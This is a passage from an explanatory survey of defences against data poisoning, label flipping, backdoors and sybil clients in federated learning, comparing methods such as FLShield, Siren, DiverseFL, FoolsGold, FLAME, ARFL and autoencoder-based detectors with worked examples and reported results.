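*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection and has clients test smaller groups of updates instead. Clients who tested each update separately could try to reconstruct its owner's data, so the server blends updates before sending them out. In one version, it groups similar updates and averages each group. In the other, it makes one blend per client, taking a quarter from that client's update and the rest from other updates that point in a similar direction.

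Each tester measures how much a blend lowers the loss on each class, compared with the previous shared model. The server discards reports that look unusual and averages the rest. It then scores each blend by its worst class and keeps the better half. Finally, it caps the length of each update used in those blends and averages the updates.

Scoring by the worst class is important because an attack may damage only one. Suppose two blends lower the loss by these amounts:

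| Blend | Class A | Class B | Class C | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mostly malicious | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

The malicious blend can be detected by its worst-class score, even though its average score is better. When Kabir and colleagues used the average score in a label-flipping test on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on the attacked class fell from 83.6% to 73.0%.

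The next table shows attack success rates, in per cent, when 40% of clients were malicious. The label-flipping attack relabelled cars as trucks on CIFAR-10 and coats as shirts on Fashion-MNIST. The backdoor attack split its trigger among several clients. The last row gives the results when the server was told which updates were malicious and removed them.

| Defence | Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST |
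|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 42.1 | 36.0 | 66.3 | 56.2 |
| FLTrust | 35.3 | 21.0 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
| FLShield, grouped updates | 5.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| FLShield, one blend per client | 6.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Perfect removal | 4.5 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

FLShield came close to perfect removal and did much better than FLTrust against label flipping. The two defences performed about the same against an attack on general accuracy, both keeping CIFAR-10 accuracy at 80 to 81%.

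Kabir and colleagues also tested two strategies in which testers lied to promote malicious blends while keeping their reports normal-looking. The server still caught every malicious update in seven of eight combinations of strategy, attack and version, and 90% in the eighth. In a test without the filter for unusual reports, it caught only 10% of malicious updates, and accuracy on the attacked class fell to 15.7%. The filter works only if most testers are honest, so FLShield also depends on the odds of choosing a mostly honest panel.

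Testing also depends on the testers' data covering the attacked class. A tester with too few examples of a class can leave that class's score blank, and the server fills the gap from other reports. Kabir and colleagues found that testers with different data reported very similar scores, but in that experiment half of each client's examples came from one class and the other half from the remaining classes. If only a few clients have records of a rare disease, a few malicious testers could dominate its scores.

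In these tests, FLShield detected backdoors without having seen their triggers because triggered examples took the place of clean ones in each training batch. The malicious updates therefore improved ordinary predictions less than honest updates did. When the attackers used few enough triggered examples to pass FLShield's check, the backdoor was too weak to work even under plain averaging. An attacker who trains longer or has more clean data might avoid this trade-off.

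Because the server keeps only half the blends, the version with one blend per client would also discard half the updates even if every client were honest. Kabir and colleagues report that FLShield sometimes produced a better model than perfect removal, because it also filtered out honest updates that generalised poorly. That helps average accuracy, but such updates could come from the only clients with an unusual kind of data. The method also needs a set of classes to compare, and they expect it to be difficult to adapt to text generation and recommendation systems.

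Some recent designs extend checks between clients to systems with no central server. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) uses each client's neighbours in the network to detect backdoors. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) uses a blockchain's consensus process as a defence.

### Alarms that the server checks

*Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives clients a smaller role. Every client sets aside some of its data for testing and keeps the model it trained in the previous round. When a new shared model arrives, the client compares the two models' accuracy on its test data. If the shared model isn't better by at least a set margin, the client sends an alarm and continues training its own model.

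If there are no alarms, the server averages all the updates. If there are, it measures the accuracy of the clients' models on a clean test set of its own and takes one of three courses:

- If the models from alarming clients differ widely in accuracy, the server keeps the good ones and ignores all the silent clients.
- If they are similar and clearly better than the best silent client's model, it keeps all the alarming clients and ignores the silent ones.
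- If they are similar but not clearly better, it treats the alarms as false and keeps only good models from silent clients.

In the first two cases, the server also reverts to the shared model from the previous round. As a further check, it excludes any update whose direction is more than 90 degrees from that of the most accurate update.

With 40% of clients malicious, Siren's final model was 90.94% accurate, compared with a baseline of 91.46% and 89.47% for Krum, a margin over Krum of only 1.5 percentage points. Siren's main theoretical advantage is that it needs just one honest client, since the server doesn't count votes. But this works only because the server has a clean test set, which it uses to decide whom to believe when clients raise alarms.

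The third course can penalise a client for raising an alarm in good faith. Suppose a hospital has unusual patients and raises an alarm because its own model serves them better than the shared one. If its model does no better on the server's more typical test data than those of clients that raised no alarm, the server classes the alarm as false and excludes the hospital's update. Repeated exclusions lead to a ban, although Guo and colleagues include a way to readmit clients because they recognise that differences in data can cause such mistakes. Their *Siren+* combines the alarms with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individual records.

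### A separate reference for every client

FLTrust and Siren judge all clients by one server dataset, which disadvantages clients with unusual data. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) introduces DiverseFL, which avoids this by giving each client its own reference. Before training, every client sends 1 to 3% of its data to a secure enclave, a protected area of the server's processor that even the server's operator should be unable to read.

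In each round, the enclave trains the current model on a client's sample to produce a reference update, $\tilde\Delta_j$. It accepts the client's actual update, $z_j$, only if

$$\tilde\Delta_j \cdot z_j > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 < \frac{\|z_j\|}{\|\tilde\Delta_j\|} < 2$$

The update must therefore be within 90 degrees of the reference and between half and twice the reference's length. The enclave averages the updates that pass. An update from a hospital that treats only one disease no longer has to resemble the others, because the enclave checks it against that hospital's own sample.

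Prakash and colleagues tested DiverseFL on 23 clients with very different data. When five faulty clients sent random noise, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 81.0% when the server knew which clients to exclude. With 17 faulty clients, both figures were 28.5%. DiverseFL still identified the faulty updates well enough to match perfect exclusion, but most clients held examples of only one or two classes, and the server couldn't recover what the excluded clients would have contributed.

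The design assumes that clients are honest but may malfunction during training. A malicious client could defeat it by flipping labels before choosing the sample. Its updates would then point in the same wrong direction as its reference and pass the test. A clinic that regularly records one disease as another would pass for the same reason, even without intending to deceive. DiverseFL can therefore detect training that departs from a client's sample, but not errors in the sample itself.

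Enclaves can also protect updates during testing. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), each client's machine runs an enclave that tests other clients' models on the client's data without revealing those models to the client. The enclave doesn't check whether the client's data are sound either.

### Clients trusted by name

An operator can choose testers it knows, such as a particular hospital or devices that belong to its staff, instead of drawing them at random. An attacker can't dilute such a group by registering fake clients. However, the attacker may learn which clients to target, and a compromised one can keep influencing the model until someone notices, whereas a bad random panel lasts only one round.

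The risk depends on how the operator combines the named clients. Suppose there are three and each has a 5% chance of compromise. If any one of them can mislead the defence, for example because the server averages their updates to form a reference, the chance of trouble is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

Adding more trusted clients makes this worse. If the server instead follows the majority, an attacker must compromise two of the three, and the chance falls to 0.7%. Both figures assume that the compromises are independent. If all three hospitals use the same software supplier, one break-in at the supplier could compromise them all, so the true risk under majority voting could be close to 5%.

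An operator can combine the two approaches by checking every client's identity and then drawing random panels from the clients it admits. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses identity checks to keep fake clients out of a health-records federation. These checks limit how many panel seats one attacker can get, but they don't show that a genuine hospital's records are correct.

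A trusted client can be honest and well protected and still have wrong data. Suppose a trusted hospital has recorded 20 of its 100 cases of disease A as disease B. A model that diagnoses all 100 correctly scores 80% on the hospital's records, while a model that repeats the hospital's mistakes scores 100%. The hospital would therefore prefer the worse model when used as a tester, and would steer other clients towards the same mistakes when used as a reference.

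BaFFLe's test is less sensitive to this problem because it measures changes in the error rates. If the hospital's labels are consistently wrong, the 20-point error appears both before and after each round and largely cancels out. A sudden shift towards the hospital's mistakes would also look suspicious, even though it would reduce the measured error. But if the model had already learned those mistakes, the hospital could vote against an update that corrected them.

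## Judging clients against one another

A server without trusted data or trusted clients can still compare its clients with each other, but this only shows which clients are alike. To decide which are honest, the server's operator has to assume something about honest clients, for example that they are the majority or that no two of them are nearly identical.

### Keeping the largest group

Shen, Tople and Saxena introduced an early method of this kind, Auror, in 2016. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), outlines how Auror works. The server picks out the model's most important parameters, called indicative features, and collects the changes clients propose to each. It then sorts the changes into groups with a clustering algorithm and removes small groups that lie far from the rest. If seven clients out of ten propose to raise an indicative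 feature by about 0.10 and three propose to lower it by about 0.30, the server keeps the seven clients' changes and removes the other three.

Auror needs an honest majority for every indicative feature, and it can't distinguish an honest minority from a malicious one. In the earlier example with ten hospitals, it would probably remove the two that treat a rare disease. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) describe a harsher version that always splits clients into two groups and discards the smaller one. They point out that this may remove many honest clients even when nobody is attacking.

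Later methods often compare the directions of whole updates. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' updates, much as FLTrust compares each client's update with the server's, and groups clients whose updates have similar directions. Other methods still select part of each update first. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) clusters selected gradients and reports that this works regardless of how the data are distributed among clients.

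### Penalising clients that agree too closely

FoolsGold, the method that Fung and colleagues propose, treats close agreement as a warning sign. It targets sybils, which are fake clients run by one attacker. Honest clients have different data, so their updates should differ. Sybils all push the model towards the same goal, so their updates should look alike over many rounds. The server calculates each client's weight in five steps:

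1. It adds up all the updates the client has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between these totals for every pair of clients, counting only the parameters that matter most to the model's output or giving them more weight.
3. It records each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$.
4. If client $j$ has a higher $v$ than client $i$, it multiplies $i$'s similarity to $j$ by $v_i/v_j$. This "pardons" an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil, because the sybil resembles other sybils even more.
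5. It subtracts the client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and divides the result by the largest such value among all clients. A final formula stretches the scale. With the standard setting, values below about 0.38 become 0 and values above about 0.62 become 1.

In the main test, ten honest clients each held the images of a single digit from MNIST. When the server simply averaged the clients' updates, two sybils with images of 1 labelled as 7 made the model classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the same attack even with 990 sybils and ten honest clients. More sybils make the attack easier to detect, because the server has more pairs of matching updates to find.

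FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, because the attacker has no accomplice to resemble. In one such test, on network traffic, it also penalised an honest client by mistake. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum, which can remove a lone outlier. The combination stopped five sybils and a lone attacker acting at the same time, which neither rule did alone.

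Attackers can also make their sybils look different from one another. Suppose two sybils both want to send (1, 0). If they send (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, their cosine similarity is −0.8, but the sum is still (2, 0). The server can defeat this by comparing only the most important parameters, provided the added noise falls on unimportant ones. In the MNIST test, FoolsGold stopped the attack when the server compared fewer than 10% of the parameters. When it compared only 1%, honest clients began to look alike and accuracy fell.

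An attacker who knows the method can have sybils send malicious updates only when the similarity between those updates is below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, Fung and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs at least ten sybils for each honest client whose data work against the attack. That many sybils would be hard to obtain if each had to be a stolen phone, but not if anyone can register emulated phones.

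Comparing every pair of clients takes a lot of computation in large federations. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found FoolsGold much more resistant to sybils than FedAvg on CIFAR-10, but noted that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. A thousand clients form about 500,000 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. The server also needs to see individual updates, so FoolsGold doesn't work with secure aggregation.

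### Opposite verdicts from the same similarities

Suppose five clients have the following cosine similarities, both in the current round and over their histories:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

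A server that keeps the majority group accepts A, B and C and rejects D and E, while FoolsGold does the reverse. Each client's highest similarity to any other client is 0.95 for A, B and C and 0.10 for D and E. FoolsGold subtracts these values from 1, which gives 0.05 and 0.90, then divides both by 0.90 to get about 0.06 and 1. Its last step turns these into weights of exactly 0 and 1.

Either verdict could be right. A, B and C might be general hospitals with similar patients, while D and E have faulty records. Or D and E might be honest specialist clinics, while A, B and C are fake clients run by one attacker. As with the 90 reports in the earlier example, no formula can distinguish the two cases.

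The operator must judge in advance how similar honest clients are likely to be and how easily an attacker could create fake ones (sybils). Majority clustering suits a federation with verified members and similar data, while FoolsGold suits one with open registration and very different data. Even where FoolsGold suits the federation, two honest clinics that share most of their patients could look like sybils.

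Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold is less sensitive to the data than this suggests. They varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and fewer than 1% of the attacked images received the attacker's label in any combination. They attribute this to honest clients training on random batches, which keeps their updates somewhat different. But Nguyen and colleagues found that FoolsGold failed completely on CIFAR-10 when images were assigned to clients at random. Their attacker trained malicious updates to stay close to honest ones, whereas the sybils in the overlap test only trained on wrong labels.

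### Splitting clients without naming the honest ones

In *Clustered Federated Learning*, Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) instead use similarities to give each group of clients its own model. They argue that a single model can't serve clients whose data conflict, for instance when half of them find people with glasses attractive and the other half don't. They treat malicious clients as a special case of such conflict.

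The server first trains one shared model until it stops improving. At that point the clients' gradients, weighted by their amounts of data, cancel out. If there are two groups with shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the data and average losses $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

$$a_1\nabla R_1 + a_2\nabla R_2 = 0$$

If the groups' data are compatible, both gradients are zero and one model is enough. If they conflict, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 0 for six clients and 10 for four others, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. If all clients have equal amounts of data, the shared model settles at 4, where the gradient is 4 for each of the six and −6 for each of the four. The cosine similarity is 1 within each group and −1 between them, so the server can separate the groups perfectly.

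Real gradients contain sampling noise, so the server looks for the split that minimizes the highest similarity between any client on one side and any client on the other. When the clients form two groups, the paper's theorem implies that this split is correct if the error in every client's gradient is less than about 71% of the length of its group's true gradient. The server can then split each side again if its members still disagree.

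In the example, the server cannot determine whether the six clients or the four have sound data. That is a problem if the operator wants one model for everyone and has to discard a group, but not if each group gets its own model, because corrupted clients then spoil only their own.

In *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) tested clustered learning in this second role. They used FEMNIST, with 1,039 clients each holding one person's handwriting, and randomly shuffled the labels of some clients. With 30% of clients corrupted, the method reached 81.2% accuracy, almost as high as without corruption. With 50% corrupted, average accuracy was 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 36.4 percentage points over five runs. They explain that the method couldn't identify the corrupted group. The large spread is consistent with the server choosing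 correctly in about two of the five runs and getting a nearly useless model in the others.

Splitting clients into groups can also give attackers a majority within a group. If a server divides 100 clients into ten equal groups, six malicious clients in the same group outnumber its four honest members. Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, report that existing defences are inadequate in clustered systems, whose robustness has been little studied.

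### Adding clipping and noise

FLAME also keeps the majority, but it doesn't rely on clustering alone. Nguyen and colleagues designed it against backdoors. In each round, the server:

1. groups the updates by cosine similarity with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and labels everything outside them as outliers;
2. keeps only a group that contains more than half of the clients;
3. shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length of all the updates, including the rejected ones;
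4. averages the results with equal weights and adds random noise in proportion to the median length.

FLAME requires a majority group, which prevents a trick that also works against 2-means on losses. In that trick, a few absurd updates take up one of the two groups, so the other malicious updates end up with the honest ones. FLAME can reject both sets of malicious updates separately, because neither is large enough to be a majority.

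The noise is meant to erase any remaining backdoor, and the server needs less of it if the worst updates are removed first. In a test on network-intrusion data with 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone stopped the backdoor only at a level that reduced accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Nguyen and colleagues' proof about the noise covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

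The next table shows their comparison with older methods, in per cent. The attacker trained each malicious update to stay close to honest ones and then adjusted its length. Accuracy on the Reddit task was only 22.7% even without an attack, because predicting the next word is difficult.

| Defence | Reddit, backdoor success | Reddit, accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Network data, backdoor success | Network data, accuracy |
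|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22.6 | 81.9 | 89.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Auror | 100 | 22.5 | 100 | 26.1 | 100 | 96.6 |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 22.5 | 100 | 52.3 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Median | 0 | 22.0 | 0 | 50.1 | 0 | 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 91.9 | 0 | 99.8 |

On CIFAR-10, Auror and FoolsGold led to lower accuracy and higher backdoor success than no defence. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some defences remove many honest updates but too few malicious ones, which increases the attacker's share of the average. FoolsGold succeeded on Reddit, where people's writing differs greatly. This fits its assumption that honest clients' updates differ from one another.

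FLAME's clustering can fail in the same way. In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each of them poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%. Their updates left no clear gap between the honest and malicious groups. With clustering alone, the server rejected only honest updates, about two-thirds of those it kept were malicious, and the backdoor succeeded every time. When the researchers added clipping and noise, the backdoor never succeeded, although the clustering was hardly any better. They say this is because malicious updates close to honest ones have less effect, so the noise can cancel it.

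Like other majority rules, FLAME stops working once more than half of the clients are malicious. *MUDGUARD* (2025) proposes a clustering method for malicious majorities. Because this method can't assume that most clients are honest, it has to assume something else about the honest ones.

### Comparing how models represent the same inputs

FLARE (Wang et al., 2022) uses data on the server to make the comparison between clients more informative. The server runs the same auxiliary examples through every client's model and records the internal representations, the numbers that a late layer produces for each example. It then gives less weight to models whose representations differ from most of the others.

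This measures what an update does to the model, whereas comparing parameters treats a change as important even if it hardly affects any prediction. Unlike a root dataset, the auxiliary data provide only common inputs for the comparison, not correct answers, so they don't need labels. The result still depends on which clients agree. If the table of five clients contained similarities between representations instead of updates, the server would have the same choice between A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other.

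In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, Palit (2025) criticises FLARE and FLTrust for judging each round separately, which lets attackers adapt. Palit's alternative builds up a record of each client from the direction and length of its updates and their effect on a small validation set. A learning algorithm then decides when to raise or lower the client's weight.

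The results suggest that memory alone doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them malicious, the backdoor still succeeded 41% of the time. The system scored 0.53 at ranking malicious clients as more suspicious than honest ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Weighting clients by the losses they report

Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning (ARFL), the method that Li and colleagues propose, compares clients by how well the shared model fits their data. It learns the model and the clients' weights together by minimising

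$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{m_i}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell_i$ is client $i$'s average loss on its own training data, $m_i$ is its number of examples and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The first sum favours clients with low losses. The second discourages the server from relying on too few examples, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

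For a fixed model, the best weights have a simple form, which one can rearrange as

$$w_i = \frac{m_i}{\lambda}\max(0,\; c-\ell_i), \qquad c = \bar\ell_p + \frac{\lambda}{N_p}$$

Only the $p$ clients with the lowest losses receive any weight. Their average loss is $\bar\ell_p$, and they have $N_p$ examples in total. A client's weight falls linearly as its loss rises and reaches zero at the cut-off $c$.

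Suppose five clients with 100 examples each report losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.8 and 2.2. With $\lambda = 500$, the cut-off is 2.075 and the clients' weights are, in the same order, 33.5%, 31.5%, 29.5%, 5.5% and zero. With $\lambda = 250$, the cut-off falls to about 1.33 and the fourth client's weight also drops to zero. A very large $\lambda$ gives the same weights as FedAvg, and a very small one gives all the weight to the client with the lowest loss.

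In each round, the server sends the model to a random selection of clients. Each client measures its loss, trains the model, and returns the loss and the trained model. The server averages the trained models using the current weights, then recalculates the weights from every client's most recent loss.

### What the bound and the tests show

Li and colleagues derive the objective from a bound on the model's expected loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

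$$\epsilon_w(\theta) \le \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + 2\sum_i w_i\mathcal R_i + 3\sqrt{\frac{M^2\log(4/\delta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $\mathcal R_i$ again reflects how easily the models can fit random noise and $M$ is the largest possible loss. It resembles Konstantinov and Lampert's bound, but it has no term for each source's distance from a root dataset. That is possible because $\epsilon_w$ is the expected loss on the clients' own data, mixed according to the weights, and not on a separate target. If all the weight went to a client with flipped labels, the theorem would limit the model's loss on flipped labels. It therefore gives no guarantee of robustness unless low loss really does indicate good data.

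ARFL worked very well in some experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent when corrupted clients shuffled their labels at random, using IID data from CIFAR-10 and non-IID data from FEMNIST.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 30% corrupted | CIFAR-10, 50% corrupted | FEMNIST, clean | FEMNIST, 30% corrupted | FEMNIST, 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.6 | 61.2 | 47.0 | 82.1 | 61.9 | 39.7 |
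| Multi-Krum | 67.0 | 59.3 | 52.3 | 79.4 | 57.5 | 42.4 |
| Clustered learning | 71.7 | 52.5 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 36.0 |
| ARFL | 73.4 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 81.4 |

ARFL lost less than four percentage points of accuracy even with half the clients corrupted. The results were similar when each corrupted client gave all its examples one randomly chosen label. When corrupted clients added noise to their images instead, plain averaging (FedAvg) did about as well as ARFL. With 30% of clients corrupted, ARFL beat FedAvg by only about one percentage point at predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

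The results on clean data don't show how much the protection reduces performance. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the total number of examples when the data was corrupted, but to 10,000 times that number when it was clean, which makes ARFL almost identical to FedAvg. A real operator wouldn't know whether the data was corrupted, so they wouldn't know which setting to use.

The choice of $\lambda$ affected accuracy in a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment with skewed data, where three of the ten clients had shuffled labels. Accuracy was highest with $\lambda$ equal to the total number of examples, and all three corrupted clients then had zero weight after 350 rounds. The lowest values of $\lambda$ kept only one client and produced a poor model, while the highest gave the corrupted clients enough weight to harm the model.

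### When a low loss does not mean good data

Like majority clustering, ARFL treats agreement as evidence of honesty, so it assumes that corrupted clients don't cooperate. If a client's labels are shuffled, a model has no pattern to learn and the client's loss stays high. Clients that each give all their data one randomly chosen label mostly choose different labels, so they pull the model in different directions. This helps explain how ARFL kept accuracy above 79% on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, with 70% of clients corrupted. If the corrupted clients all chose the same label, a model that always predicted it would have low losses on their data and high losses on the honest clients' data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle such high corruption rates when corrupted clients coordinate.

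It also assumes that clients report their losses truthfully, which the server cannot check directly. If the fifth client in the example reports a loss of 0 instead of 2.2, its weight at $\lambda = 500$ rises from zero to 32.5%, the largest of the five, and the fourth client's weight falls from 5.5% to zero.

Honest reports can mislead the server too. Suppose the fourth client is a hospital that treats a rare disease, and its loss is 1.8 because the model has seen few such patients. ARFL gives it little weight, so the model learns little from it and its loss is likely to stay high. ARFL removes clients with shuffled labels by the same process. Li and colleagues concede that a small $\lambda$ is unfair to clients whose data are hard to learn, and that corrupted data are difficult to distinguish from data that are merely different. A hospital with miscoded records could also report a loss of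 1.8, and the server would give it the same weight.

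## Detectors trained on the server to recognise bad updates

A server can check each new update with a separate model, called a detector, instead of comparing clients with one another. The operator trains the detector in advance on examples of normal updates and sometimes on examples of attacks. These examples are the detector's trust anchor, because it will treat whatever the normal examples contain as normal.

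### Updates that are hard to reconstruct

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses its input into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. If an update $u$ comes back as $\tilde u$, its reconstruction error is

$$\mathrm{Err}(u) = \|u - \tilde u\|^2$$

Because so little information passes between the halves, the autoencoder can only rebuild inputs that follow the patterns in its training data. Suppose that in every normal update the second parameter changes twice as much as the first, as in (1, 2) or (2, 4). These updates all lie on one line, so a single number can describe each of them, and the autoencoder can learn to rebuild them almost perfectly. The closest it can get to the update (2, −1) is (0, 0), which gives a squared error of 5. A simple linear autoencoder would also rebuild (−1, −2), a normal update with its sign reversed.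 Non-linear layers can avoid this by learning which part of the line normal updates occupy.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an autoencoder on models that the server had collected from clients before detection began. To keep the autoencoder small, they gave it only 3,000 randomly chosen parameters from one layer. They tested it on FEMNIST with 20 clients per round, 30% of them corrupted. When the server removed clients with above-average reconstruction errors, the shared model was almost as accurate as one trained with FedAvg and no attack. Against an attack that reversed signs, it was at least 10% more accurate than a model trained with the geometric median.

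This version depends on the early clients having been honest. Li, Cheng and colleagues' follow-up, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020), produces the examples without any clients, by training the same kind of model centrally on public data and recording its parameters after every step. It also switches to a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution and passes a random draw from it to the decoder.

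Honest clients' updates differ from central ones because each client has its own data, but in the researchers' plots malicious updates differed much more. They also argue that an attacker whose updates stay close to normal does little harm. For linear regression, they show that the expected damage in one step is proportional to the malicious clients' share of the total weight and grows with the noise they add. This argument is weaker over many rounds, because small changes in the same direction can add up. It also offers little evidence about backdoors, which need to change only a few predictions.

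In the 2020 tests, the server selected 100 clients per round, 20 to 50 of them malicious, and the data were non-IID. The backdoor attacks made the model classify 7s as 5s, or tweets containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. The table gives the detector's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and combines precision (the share of flagged clients that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious clients that are flagged).

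| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed signs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The public data in these tests were the test portions of the same three datasets, so they closely matched the clients' data. The MNIST test portion has 10,000 images, 100 times as many as FLTrust usually used. An operator with that much representative data could train a reasonable digit classifier without any clients.

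A detector that examines parameters may also work for only one training run. Neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing what a network computes, so two equally good networks that started from different random parameters can have very different parameter lists. The central and federated runs should therefore probably start from the same parameters.

### Where to set the threshold

In both papers, the server sets the threshold at the mean reconstruction error of the current round, so attackers can't know it in advance. If five clients have errors of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the mean is 3 and the server removes only the fifth client.

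Unless all the errors are equal, however, at least one is above the mean. If all five clients are honest and have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the server still removes two of them. Li, Cheng and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy when every client is honest, but average accuracy could hide the repeated removal of a few clients with unusual data. Attackers can also manipulate the mean. If the other errors are 1, 1, 2 and 9, an error of 1,000 raises the mean to about 203, so the server keeps the update with an error of 9.

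The 2019 paper also proposes a softer method, which reduces a client's weight instead of removing the client:

$$A_k = \frac{1 + \mathrm{Err}_k}{1 + \min_j \mathrm{Err}_j}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

Here $n_k$ is the client's number of examples, $\alpha_k$ is its weight and $L$ sets how strongly errors reduce that weight. With $L = 2$ and equal amounts of data, the errors 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 give weights of about 34%, 34%, 15%, 15% and 1%. But if all five errors were 100 times smaller, the last client would get about 18%, because the formula adds 1 to each error. The protection therefore depends on the scale of the parameters, which is unrelated to whether a client is honest.

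### When most alarms are false

Suppose a server screens 1,000 clients, 1% of them malicious, with a detector that flags 95% of malicious clients and 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 malicious clients and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones. Only 16% of the flagged clients are malicious.

Excluding flagged clients for one round may be worthwhile, since the malicious share falls from 1% to about 0.05% and the server loses 5% of the honest updates. Permanent bans do much more harm. If false alarms occur at random, the server would ban more than half of the honest clients within 14 rounds.

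The server could wait until a client triggers two alarms in a row before acting. If the detector's mistakes are independent between rounds, about 9 malicious and 2.5 honest clients would trigger both, so 78% of the flagged clients would be malicious. But if the same 49.5 honest clients trigger the alarm every time because their data are unusual, the second test clears none of them.

This problem is hard to see in tests with many malicious clients. If 30% of clients were malicious, the same detector would flag 285 malicious and 35 honest clients, for an F1 score of 0.92. If 1% were malicious, its F1 score would be 0.28. High F1 scores from tests with 20 to 50% malicious clients are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work in a phone app where an attacker controls fewer than 1% of devices.

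### Learning from an initial period without attackers

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, need no public data. They assume that the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds contain no attackers and learn what is normal from the clients themselves. In each of these "safe rounds", the server:

1. takes the part of each client's gradient that belongs to the model's last layer and computes the cosine similarity between every pair;
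2. splits the clients into two groups by clustering and keeps the larger, denser one;
3. records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that group.

The averages of these figures over the safe rounds, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, define a Gaussian (normal) distribution. In later rounds, the server computes a similarity score $s_i$ for each client and accepts the update only if

$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

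With $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $z = 2$, the server accepts scores from 0.5 to 0.7. If honest scores followed the distribution exactly, it would wrongly reject about 5% of honest clients each round, as in the example with 1,000 clients. The server can also reject an update for being too similar to others.

The experiments had 50 clients with non-IID data, and 5 to 25% of the clients were malicious. The attackers relabelled one class as another. The table shows the percentage of examples from the attacked class that the final model still classified correctly, after five safe rounds.

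| Dataset and malicious share | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic, 5% | 36.1 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| Darknet traffic, 10% | 60.2 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 74.8 | 88.4 |
| Darknet traffic, 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 25% | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| EMNIST digits, 25% | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield performed best in every row. The paper's main claim, an improvement of 43% to 65%, matches the first row, where GShield beat FLAME by 43 percentage points and the trimmed mean by 65. GShield's advantage on images was much smaller. On the darknet data, the older rules did far better with 10% of clients malicious than with 5%, so chance or the choice of malicious clients probably affected the results considerably.

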